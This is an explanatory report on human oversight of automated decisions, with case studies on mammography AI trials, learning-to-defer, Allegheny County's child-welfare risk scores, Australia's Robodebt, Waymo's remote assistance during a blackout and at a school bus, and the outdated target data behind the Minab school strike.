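The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit, an 18% increase, meets that test. The trial therefore supports the claim that the AI method is not much worse than double reading. It doesn't show that the method reduces interval cancers, because a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance.

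*Sensitivity*, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% with double reading (262 of 355), a statistically significant difference. It came mostly from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, not from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of those 76 would probably have been found at the next screening. Others might never have caused symptoms, particularly among the 23 that had not spread into surrounding tissue.

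Additional readers could not have found every interval cancer, because some screening mammograms show no sign of the cancer. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even in hindsight, they saw no sign of cancer in 82 of the women (68.9%).

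A different kind of scan might supply information that a mammogram lacks. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial, in which an AI scored mammograms that radiologists had already judged normal. Women with scores in the top 6.9% could join the trial, which randomly assigned them to have an MRI scan or not. For those assigned to MRI, a high score led to new data rather than another reading of the same mammogram.

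### Learning from past cases whom to trust

CoDoC, a system from Google, directly assesses whether a radiologist would do better than the AI, which high risk or high uncertainty alone does not show. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and a journal published the final version in 2023. CoDoC is a simple form of learning to defer that works with an existing AI and needs only three facts about each past patient: the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease.

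CoDoC uses these records to estimate, for each part of the score range, whether the AI or the clinicians did better. Its designers first choose a weight λ between 0 and 1 for finding disease, which leaves 1 − λ for avoiding false alarms. If the AI would call a patient healthy, asking a clinician changes the answer only when the clinician would call the patient ill. In that part of the range, deferral is therefore worthwhile when

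λ × P(score here, clinician says ill | ill) > (1 − λ) × P(score here, clinician says ill | healthy)

Suppose λ is 0.5. In one band of scores that the AI classifies as healthy, clinicians correctly identified 3% of all the women with cancer and wrongly recalled 1% of all the healthy women, so CoDoC would defer to clinicians in that band. In a lower band, the figures are 0.1% and 1%, so it would keep the AI's answer. The same reasoning applies in reverse to scores that the AI classifies as ill.

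When the past data include few cancers, one or two unusual patients could determine where deferral begins and ends. CoDoC reduces this risk by smoothing estimates over neighboring scores. Smoothing made little difference when there were many past cases, but it improved results on a small American dataset with 26 cancers to learn from.

Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) report in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that CoDoC typically accepts the AI's very low and very high scores and defers those in the middle to clinicians. This can resemble decision referral, except that CoDoC defers middle scores only if clinicians have done better than the AI on them.

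The researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women. They compared it with Britain's version of double reading, in which the second reader can see the first one's opinion and a third may settle disagreements. At one setting, CoDoC found about as many cancers (68.3% against 67.6%) and correctly cleared slightly more healthy women (96.9% against 96.1%). Human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman.

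Tests on chest X-rays from Bangladesh showed that deferral doesn't always help. Five commercial AI systems had screened 23,954 people for tuberculosis, and CoDoC improved on three of them but not on the two best. To find out whether a better rule might have worked, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC use up to ten separate deferral ranges and train on the test cases. Even then, it hardly did better than those two systems alone. Deferring the cases the AI was uncertain about helped little because the radiologists did no better than the AI on them. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for reviews.

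CoDoC also adapted to a new screening center. The researchers applied a mammogram AI trained elsewhere to women at an American center, where it was less accurate than before. The radiologists there could also consult three-dimensional images, which give more information than a standard mammogram. After learning from the center's past cases, CoDoC found 6.9 percentage points more of the cancers than a single radiologist, with 55% fewer human readings. CoDoC had no access to images, but it could benefit from what the radiologists saw because their past opinions showed where they did better than the AI.

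All these results come from historical data, and nobody had used CoDoC to treat patients.

### Poor images, missing scans and incomplete records

In these studies, people dealt with most of the information gaps. MASAI's radiologists could ask for new images if the quality was poor, and they did so for about 0.1% of the women in each group. When the software failed to produce a score, as it did for 0.7% of exams in the AI group, the exam went to standard double reading. Exams with a visible failure therefore got more human attention, but poor images that the software could still score did not, unless the single reader noticed the problem.

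Earlier scans, which let a radiologist see whether a spot is new, may also be missing. PRAIM's software used them only if they were available, and women at their first screening normally have none. In the control group, radiologists recalled 96.5 of every 1,000 women at their first screening and found 7.8 cancers, or about 12 recalls for each cancer. For women who had attended before, the figures were 25.7 and 5.2, or about 5 recalls for each cancer. The lack of earlier scans may explain part of the difference, although first screenings also find cancers that have been growing for years.

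The AI's advantage was similar in both groups, with 19.0% more cancers found at first screenings and 17.9% more at later ones, but the first figure is imprecise (confidence interval −4.6% to 48.5%). *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), a study of Google's mammogram AI on past British exams, found a particular benefit at first screenings, with 39.3% fewer recalls and 8.8% more cancers found. An AI may therefore help most when radiologists have no earlier images to compare, but neither result separates the effect of missing images from the effects of other differences between first-time and returning participants.

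Thresholds that work in one place or software version may not work in another. When Google's AI ran live at 12 British sites, without affecting anyone's care, the incoming exams differed enough from earlier ones that the researchers had to reset its thresholds. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of Transpara on Norwegian mammograms. Of the cancers that screening had found, 93.5% scored 10 with the newer version and 87.1% with version 1.7, which MASAI used. Under MASAI's rule, the rest would go to a single reader: 6.5% with the newer version and 12.9% with the older one. A software update can therefore change how much oversight patients get even if the rule stays the same.

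Hospital records have many more gaps than these screening exams, which nearly always contain the same four images. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, tested deferral on discharge summaries, structured patient records and chest X-rays. Adding a measure of the AI's uncertainty greatly reduced the number of patients it deferred to doctors. When diagnosing fluid around the lungs from X-rays, the AI deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%, with the same overall accuracy score.

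On a ward, a rule based only on risk could direct staff away from patients who need them. In the earlier example, filling in an average lactate value lowered a patient's estimated risk from 34% to 20%. A rule like MASAI's would then assign that patient fewer staff. CoDoC would also miss the problem, because it would treat a 20% estimate the same way whether it came from a complete record or a guessed value. A hospital could set up CoDoC separately for patients with and without a lactate result, if it had enough past cases from each group.

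The hospital could also copy MASAI's fallback and send every patient without a reliable score through the full human process. This added little work in MASAI because it affected few exams. Most of the South Korean patients described at the start had no lactate result, so the same rule would send most of the ward to a doctor. Limiting the rule to patients whose doctor has ordered the test and is still waiting for the result would be more practical, but none of these studies tested that.

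## Records of public agencies whose data were wrong or incomplete

An agency's file on a family depends on which offices the family has dealt with and what each wrote down, whereas mammograms nearly always contain the same four images. Two cases of errors in such data became public in enough detail to study. In a Pennsylvania child-welfare office, staff with their own sources of information reviewed risk scores that a software fault had made wrong. In Australia, the government removed most of the human review and left welfare recipients to find the missing data themselves.

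### How Allegheny County scores a call

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for people who suspect child abuse or neglect. A call screener gathers information and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. The law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as sexual abuse, so staff decide only whether to investigate the rest. Since August 2016, they have also had a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The county Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains how the first version worked.

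1. For each child on the call, the software collected more than 100 facts from 21 linked sources, including child-welfare files, publicly funded mental health and addiction treatment, and jail bookings.
2. One model estimated the chance that the child would go into foster care within two years if the county investigated. Another estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if it did not.
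3. The software turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score for any child on the call.
4. If any child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the software labeled the call a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, a supervisor could still decide not to investigate.

The software gave no score if the county knew only basic facts, such as age and address, about the people involved. Staff could therefore see that data were missing, which happened in about 10% of calls in April 2017. While the first version was in use, staff investigated 23% of calls without a score, compared with 31% of those with low scores. An empty file may be reassuring, just as a missing lactate test may mean that no doctor saw a need for one, but it may also mean that the family has just moved to the county.

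If the county had duplicate records for someone under two identification numbers and the software failed to match them, the score could leave out everything filed under the second number, with no sign that anything was missing.

### A fault that turned histories into zeros

After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had been returning 0 instead of the real value. A parent with three earlier reports could therefore appear to have none. The wrong zeros were harder for staff to notice than blanks would have been, because zero is the correct value for many families.

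De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment. They compared the scores staff had seen with the scores the software should have shown, which were recalculated later. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly correct. Some of the differences were unrelated to the fault and arose because staff had since learned more about a family, such as who the alleged abuser was.

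The study covered 11,802 calls from before and after the launch, all of which staff could choose whether to investigate. The tool clearly influenced the staff's choices. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the launch, but the share they investigated among calls that should have had the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff also followed wrong labels less often than correct ones. They investigated 66% of all calls with the mandatory label, but 57% of those that had it by mistake. The 66% includes the mistaken labels, so the rate for correct labels must have been higher.

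The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Staff investigated calls that deserved the mandatory label about as often when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low as when it was correct. Scores that were too high made less difference to what staff did, except at the top of the scale. Staff therefore seem to have been better at catching danger that the scores understated than at preventing unnecessary investigations.

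These figures do not prove that anyone recognized a wrong score, because a screener who ignored the score and relied on the call and the family's file would also have investigated many dangerous cases with low scores. Such an investigation protects the child but does not alert the county to a fault in the software. In an early survey, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. The county later added a way for them to report such scores.

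### What the staff could see

Screeners could still look up the family's correct history, because the fault affected only the values the tool retrieved. They also knew what the caller had alleged. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) notes that screeners had often relied heavily on the allegation, which the first version of the tool did not use. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Screeners who have had the tool's scores since they started the job might not do as well.

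In the laboratory experiments on private information, people had a fact that the AI was never given. Allegheny's screeners had such facts too, but they could also get data that the software was supposed to have without relying on the software. A reviewer who saw only the score and its inputs would have seen the same false zeros that the software used.

In the survey, more than 60% of screeners said that they rarely or never searched the records further when a score was high. Some had already searched them, which is good practice. Others reasoned that the score was based on the same records, but that does not make the score reliable if the software has misread them.

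Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, watched and interviewed 13 of the office's screeners and supervisors. In one case, staff thought a score was high mainly because the data included the child's father. They knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so they overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but the caller described worrying behavior by a visiting relative, and the tool had no record of the visit. Staff also discounted high scores when they thought separated parents were repeatedly reporting each other, since each report could raise the score.

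Most of these workers knew very little about how the tool worked or which data it used. The county had deliberately told them little because it worried they would change the inputs to get the score they wanted. They made a game of guessing scores in advance and discussed scores that looked odd. One screener wanted to remove a fact from the calculation, such as the father being in jail, to see how much the score changed.

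A list of inputs might have exposed the fault, because screeners could have noticed a zero next to a long history. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that the list could also have done harm if staff had trusted it and stopped opening the original records.

### Whether the overrides were good decisions

Staff seem to have chosen well, judging by what investigators found. Among investigated calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, but for only 15% of the others. Investigators could not see the scores, so the tool did not influence them directly.

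However, this outcome is known only for families that the county investigated. Staff did not investigate roughly 40% of the calls in that range whose scores were too low, so nobody knows what a visit would have found. A later report might reveal a mistake, but a child can be harmed without anyone calling again.

Discretion can also introduce prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of courts in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap in detention. By contrast, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the decisions of Allegheny County staff with an automatic rule and suggests that staff narrowed the racial gap the tool would have produced alone.

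| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Rule: investigate every high score | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Rule: investigate only mandatory scores | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

The rule that investigates every high score would cover more children than the staff did, but that probably does not explain its wider gap. In the last row, which follows from the same data, a rule that covers far fewer children also has a wider gap than the staff. But the staff's narrower gap does not prove that their decisions were better for children.

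Stapleton and colleagues first found that the tool alone was more accurate than staff using it, by 51.0% to 46.5%. The county then sent them a corrected dataset, partly because the old one had given some children more than one identification number. With the new data, staff using the tool were more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%. The researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. The finding about the racial gap held in both analyses.

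Allegheny County decided against a randomized trial, mainly for practical reasons, so its records cannot be used to separate the tool's effect from that of other changes. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports such a trial of a similar tool at an agency in Colorado. In a randomly chosen portion of the 4,681 cases, teams of social workers could consult a score based on records they already had access to, and in the rest they worked without it. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 21% lower in the group with the tool, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The gains were concentrated in complex cases, including those in which workers said they were unsure. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score helped teams spend less effort looking up a family's history and more on what had recently changed.

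The Colorado trial also gives some support to the worry about prejudice. Without the tool, workers investigated Black children much more often than other children with similar risk factors, and with it they investigated fewer of the Black children with low scores. Only 4% of the children in the trial were Black, so this result is less certain than the main one. The trial tested the effect of giving people a tool, not the effect of having people check it. Legal and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so the researchers estimated how it would have done and concluded that people with the tool probably did better.

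Staff can also use missing context as an excuse. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past or lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision. That explanation was right about the jailed father, but staff can give it for any score. A supervisor could ask which fact is missing and how much it should change the risk estimate.

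### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme used fixed rules, not machine learning, to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the scheme relied heavily on *income averaging*. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual income, so the software spread the annual figure evenly over the year.

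In an invented example of how this creates a debt, someone earns $1,600 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit, then loses the job and receives $500 a fortnight in benefits. The example's simplified rules let a recipient earn $100 a fortnight without penalty and reduce the benefit by 50 cents for each further dollar.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
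|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | $1,600 | $0 |
| Benefit paid | None | $500 |
| Earnings after averaging | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | $150 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | $350 |

The software would calculate a debt of 13 × $350 = $4,550, although the person received exactly the right amount. If someone had really earned $800 every fortnight and hidden it while claiming, the software would calculate the same debt from the same annual income, but the debt would be real. The annual figure is therefore a good reason for the agency to ask about the person's fortnightly earnings, but it isn't enough to establish that they owe money.

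Averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, pointed out in The Conversation that many benefit recipients do not. Averaging is especially likely to produce errors for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Errors were therefore most likely for people with irregular work, and the agency most needed to know those people's fortnightly earnings.

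### Moving the search for data onto the person affected

Under the earlier process, compliance officers investigated mismatches themselves and could ask employers for payroll records. Robodebt automated most of this work. Centrelink, the welfare agency, asked recipients to explain the mismatch, and if they did not supply fortnightly figures, the software could use the average. LSJ, a legal journal, describes this as shifting the burden of proof from Centrelink to the recipients.

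The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so a person who got a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips more than five years old, perhaps from an employer that had closed. Someone who had moved might never have seen the letter. In either case the information was missing, but the software proceeded as if the person had confirmed steady earnings.

This arrangement looked cheap because the agency no longer paid for much of the checking. Suppose checking each mismatch costs $100 in staff time, and 40 out of 100 mismatches are false debts of $4,550 each. Checking all 100 would cost $10,000 and spare people $182,000 in false debts, so it is worthwhile by the expected-loss reasoning in the theory section. But an agency that considers only its own budget would count the $10,000 as a cost and the $182,000 as recovered money.

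Appeals were one of the few human checks left in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, yet the scheme continued. A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt, but the software kept using the same method for everyone else. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the agency documented and reviewed overrides of the mandatory label, so it could learn from them.

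People also struggled to challenge a calculation they could not see. The New Daily (2023) reports the case of Ms. Masterton, who went to the Federal Court in 2019 and had her debt wiped. She told the Commission she still did not know how or why the agency had raised it.

Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. But the government waited until November 2019 to announce that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. By then, it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

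These totals do not measure how often the software was wrong about whether someone had been overpaid. A debt could be unlawful because the agency lacked proof, even if the person owed something, and nobody can calculate the right amount without the fortnightly earnings. The government also did not randomly assign some cases to human checks, so the records cannot show exactly how many false debts those checks would have prevented. However, arithmetic alone shows that averaging would misjudge people with irregular work.

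In September 2026, AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported plans to exempt robodebt compensation for about 125,000 people from tax and income tests. A month later, *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that some automated penalties in another part of the welfare system were about to resume. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of software errors and failures to follow social security policy. The department responsible promised software changes, better guidance and training, but advocates said the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions. Training will help staff catch a wrong penalty only if they can also check the facts behind it, as Allegheny's screeners could.

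## Incident investigations: driverless cars that asked for help, and a strike on outdated data

A driverless car that stops in traffic needs an answer within seconds, whereas an agency can take days over a family's file. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, employs remote assistants to give such answers. When it is unclear what a car should do, its software can send an assistant a question and use the reply. The assistant advises and the software makes the decision, which is the opposite of the arrangement on the hospital ward.

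### A blackout in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, including traffic signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, explains what happened to its cars. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but occasionally one asks a remote assistant to confirm its choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and many asked for confirmation at about the same time. This created a backlog, and some cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed. Waymo then suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

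On March 2, 2026, city supervisors held a hearing about the blackout. According to a summary by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve at least 63 by hand. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters heading to two fires, one at the substation. Waymo apologized, and its representatives said the surge of requests had also delayed answers on the company's hotline for first responders.

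These figures don't give a failure rate, because one car could cross dozens of dark signals and stall once. They also don't show how many cars stalled because nobody had answered a question and how many were stuck in traffic.

### Why planning for a normal day fails

Each request flagged a gap in what the car could determine, but the requests had a common cause, so they came in a surge. A staff large enough to handle unrelated requests can be far too small for that. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how many remote operators it has per car, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

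Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and 20 assistants, each of whom can answer one question a minute. On a normal day the cars send an average of 10 questions a minute, for unrelated reasons such as a badly parked truck or a closed lane. More than 20 will arrive by chance in about one minute out of 600, and the assistants will usually clear the extra questions in the next minute. The company appears to have twice the staff it needs.

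Then the power fails in an area with 300 of the cars. Over the next ten minutes, each one reaches a dark traffic signal and sends a confirmation request, which adds 30 requests a minute.

| Time since the power failed | Questions arriving per minute | Questions waiting at the end | Wait for a new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 minutes | 40 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 10 to 20 minutes | 10 | 100 | 5 minutes |
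| 20 to 30 minutes | 10 | 0 | None |

A ten-minute surge therefore causes delays for half an hour, even if each car asks only once. If the cars ask again at every dark signal, the queue will not clear until the power returns. Other questions take up half the assistants' time, so the 300 cars share 10 answers a minute, and each car gets one about every 30 minutes.

A larger fleet makes the problem easier to overlook. If an average of 10 unrelated questions arrive each minute, the number typically varies by about 3, or 30%, but with an average of 100 it varies by about 10, or only 10%. A growing company can therefore keep a smaller share of its staff in reserve and still answer promptly on normal days. A blackout, however, affects the same share of the cars whatever the size of the fleet. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked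 during smaller outages.

### Fewer questions

Answering 40 questions a minute without delay would take 40 assistants, 30 of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Waymo is instead trying to reduce the number of questions by giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. If this cut the blackout questions in the example from 30 a minute to 10, the existing 20 assistants could roughly keep up.

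This makes sense when the questions have a common cause, because one message about the outage can reach every car, while assistants have to reply to the cars one at a time. Removing the shared reason for asking may therefore be better than ranking the requests the way a hospital might when its doctors are short of time.

Waymo's account gives no figure for how often the assistants' answers changed what the cars did, so it does not show whether the cars could safely ask for help less often. The questions had little value if assistants almost always confirmed the car's own plan, but if they stopped one car in 50 from pulling out at the wrong moment, dangerous mistakes would become more common with fewer questions.

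Outage information also does not help with other shared causes, such as a flood or a mobile network failure. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars could not have received any help if wireless communications had failed too. Smith also suggests, while calling it speculation, that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow much faster than a staff shortage alone would. Some of the stopped cars blocked others, so the assistants might have needed to free particular cars first. Waymo told the supervisors that it had since created a triage system for operational problems.

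Smith also criticizes what the cars do while they wait for help. A car that pulls over can wait ten minutes with little harm, but one that stops in a traffic lane causes more problems the longer it waits. A design that relies on asking people for help therefore needs a safe way for the car to wait, as well as enough people to answer.

### A wrong answer in Austin

On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for such a bus. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the next moments from video. Its preliminary report, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives this sequence:

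1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus.
5. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

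There was no crash. The car had stopped when it should have and asked a person about the fact that mattered, at the point where a designer would want a person involved, and there is no sign of a backlog. But the person's answer made the outcome worse, because it would have been safer for the car to keep waiting for the bus.

The preliminary report does not explain the wrong answer. The question may have contributed, since it combined two questions in one. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Separate questions would at least have shown which fact the assistant disputed.

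The car could also have weighed the assistant's answer against its camera evidence instead of simply accepting it. Suppose the cameras indicate a 90% chance that a bus has active signals, and assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, the signals are active in 900, and assistants wrongly reply "No" in 45 of those. They correctly reply "No" in 95 of the other 100. So 45 of the 140 "No" replies, or 32%, are wrong.

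If driving past a bus with active signals counts as a loss of 100 units and waiting a little longer as a loss of 5, driving on after one "No" has an expected loss of 32. The car should therefore wait and ask a second assistant. A second "No" would lower the chance that the signals are active to 2.4%, and the car could then go. This assumes that the two assistants make mistakes independently. If both saw the same poor picture, the second answer might add very little.

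Waymo already knew that its cars had trouble with school buses. Federal regulators had begun looking into such incidents in October 2025, and on December 10 the company notified them of a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles. The Austin car passed the bus a month later. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, counts two failed fixes and notes that Waymo refused the school district's request to stop operating while school buses were active. A software update that helps a car recognize a bus would not prevent this kind of error unless it also changed how the car handles a mistaken reply.

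In March 2026, the NTSB was still determining the probable cause. Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months and warned against guessing its conclusions.

### A school still on the target list

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, 123 of them children. By March 11, a preliminary US military inquiry had found that American forces were responsible. Its main finding, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), was that officers at Central Command, the US headquarters for the region, had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

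The data had once been correct, because the school building used to belong to a neighboring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis, describes how the school was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016. A fence was built, watchtowers were removed, and the school gained three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. Satellite images showed these changes, and the school had had an online presence for years.

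At least one American analyst recorded in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, according to press reports that 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited in a July letter to the defense secretary. The analyst entered this in a digital tool that was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years without updating the database. Kaine (2026), one of the 25 senators, asked in a separate letter what formal procedures exist for reviewing a target after an analyst raises a concern.

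The separation between the systems was not unusual. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes reporting by the Los Angeles Times, describes at least two intelligence databases that have never been linked to the main target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The note was an unusual kind of private information, because the military had it but the people approving the strike apparently did not.

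### Warnings about age

Commanders could have known that their data were old. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources described alerts in the targeting platform to recheck old intelligence. Commanders bypassed these alerts. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that two sources told CNN senior commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

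If these accounts are right, the age of the data was declared, and only the existence of the school was hidden. An age warning shows that a record may be wrong but not what has changed. If 1% of the sites on a list changed their use each year, about 10 of 1,000 records would be out of date after one year, 96 after ten and 182 after twenty. The Decoder reports that American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

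When most entries on a list are old, most carry the same warning, and a commander in a hurry can easily dismiss all the warnings. A warning that combined the record's age with the analyst's note would have been much harder to ignore, because it would have applied to few targets and given a specific reason to check.

Checking every target against current images may have been feasible. If each check took an analyst two hours, 50 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week, and the senators note that planning for the war had taken weeks. Staff could have started with the oldest records and with sites near homes and other civilian buildings. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that a simple internet search could have revealed the school, and that even Iranian business listings included it.

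### Several reviewers with the same old record

The strike happened despite formal review. Albergotti describes a process in which military lawyers scrutinize the target list and each target is checked again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But reviewers who had outdated information and did not compare current satellite photographs with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the target. Just Security likewise argues that a legal review based on the old classification would not have exposed the error.

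Extra reviewers help only if they can find different evidence. Three reviewers who each independently catch half of all errors will together miss one in eight. But if all three see only a record that describes the building as part of a naval base, the second and third add almost nothing. Allegheny County's screeners, by contrast, had their own sources.

Two checks that might have supplied other evidence seem to have been used little or not at all. Military doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started it, although a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. According to a Bloomberg investigation summarized in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab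 Strike* (2026), specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions that changed the team's role.

Under the law of war, an attacker who is unsure whether a building such as a school is civilian must presume that it is. This rule is in a treaty that the United States has not joined but accepts in large part as custom. Just Security also stresses the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. The presumption works only when somebody has doubts, and people reading "naval facility" in an official database may have none. The duty to verify is more useful against hidden gaps in the data because it applies even when nothing looks wrong.

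### Two accounts of AI's part

The military planned the strikes with the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It also proposed ways to attack each target. With Maven's help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

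In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that human analysts were to blame. They said the base would have been a "deliberate target", selected in advance from a list that people had built over decades, and that AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. In their account, analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images or failed to record them, and AI might have prevented the mistake because it can search far more material.

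Bloomberg later reported a larger role for AI. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the school site as a target for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike, and David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

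These accounts are compatible. People maintained an incorrect record, the software passed it on as a recommendation, and some staff trusted the recommendation too much to check the record. Just Security had warned in March that such a tool might give an old classification a false air of analytical confidence. A recommendation from a system that combines many sources looks like the result of many checks, even if it repeats one old entry.

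The sources disagree about how much the AI did. The Decoder writes that Claude, a language model from Anthropic built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti says Claude scanned and summarized documents, and that language models are far from being able to make targeting decisions. Without the official findings, outsiders can't tell which description is more accurate, or whether anyone would have checked the school if a person had proposed it as a target.

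It is also possible that AI could have caught the error but nobody used it that way. According to Albergotti, the military has computer vision software that compares satellite images for changes, but reviewers normally request it only after noticing something odd. It therefore offers little protection against gaps nobody has noticed. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare target records with public sources such as Google Maps and send any conflicts to a person. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries seldom get such features because they don't often ask for them.

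### An unreleased investigation

O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings as of November 26, 2026, though an investigator from outside Central Command had submitted a report in April. A US official told Cohen that the delay since then was needed to look further into failures that went back years. Other sources told Cohen that leaders had not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike, and that Central Command had restricted access to the interviews with those involved. The official replied that the outside investigation was meant to replace that review. EconoTimes cites an October Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November 3 midterm elections.

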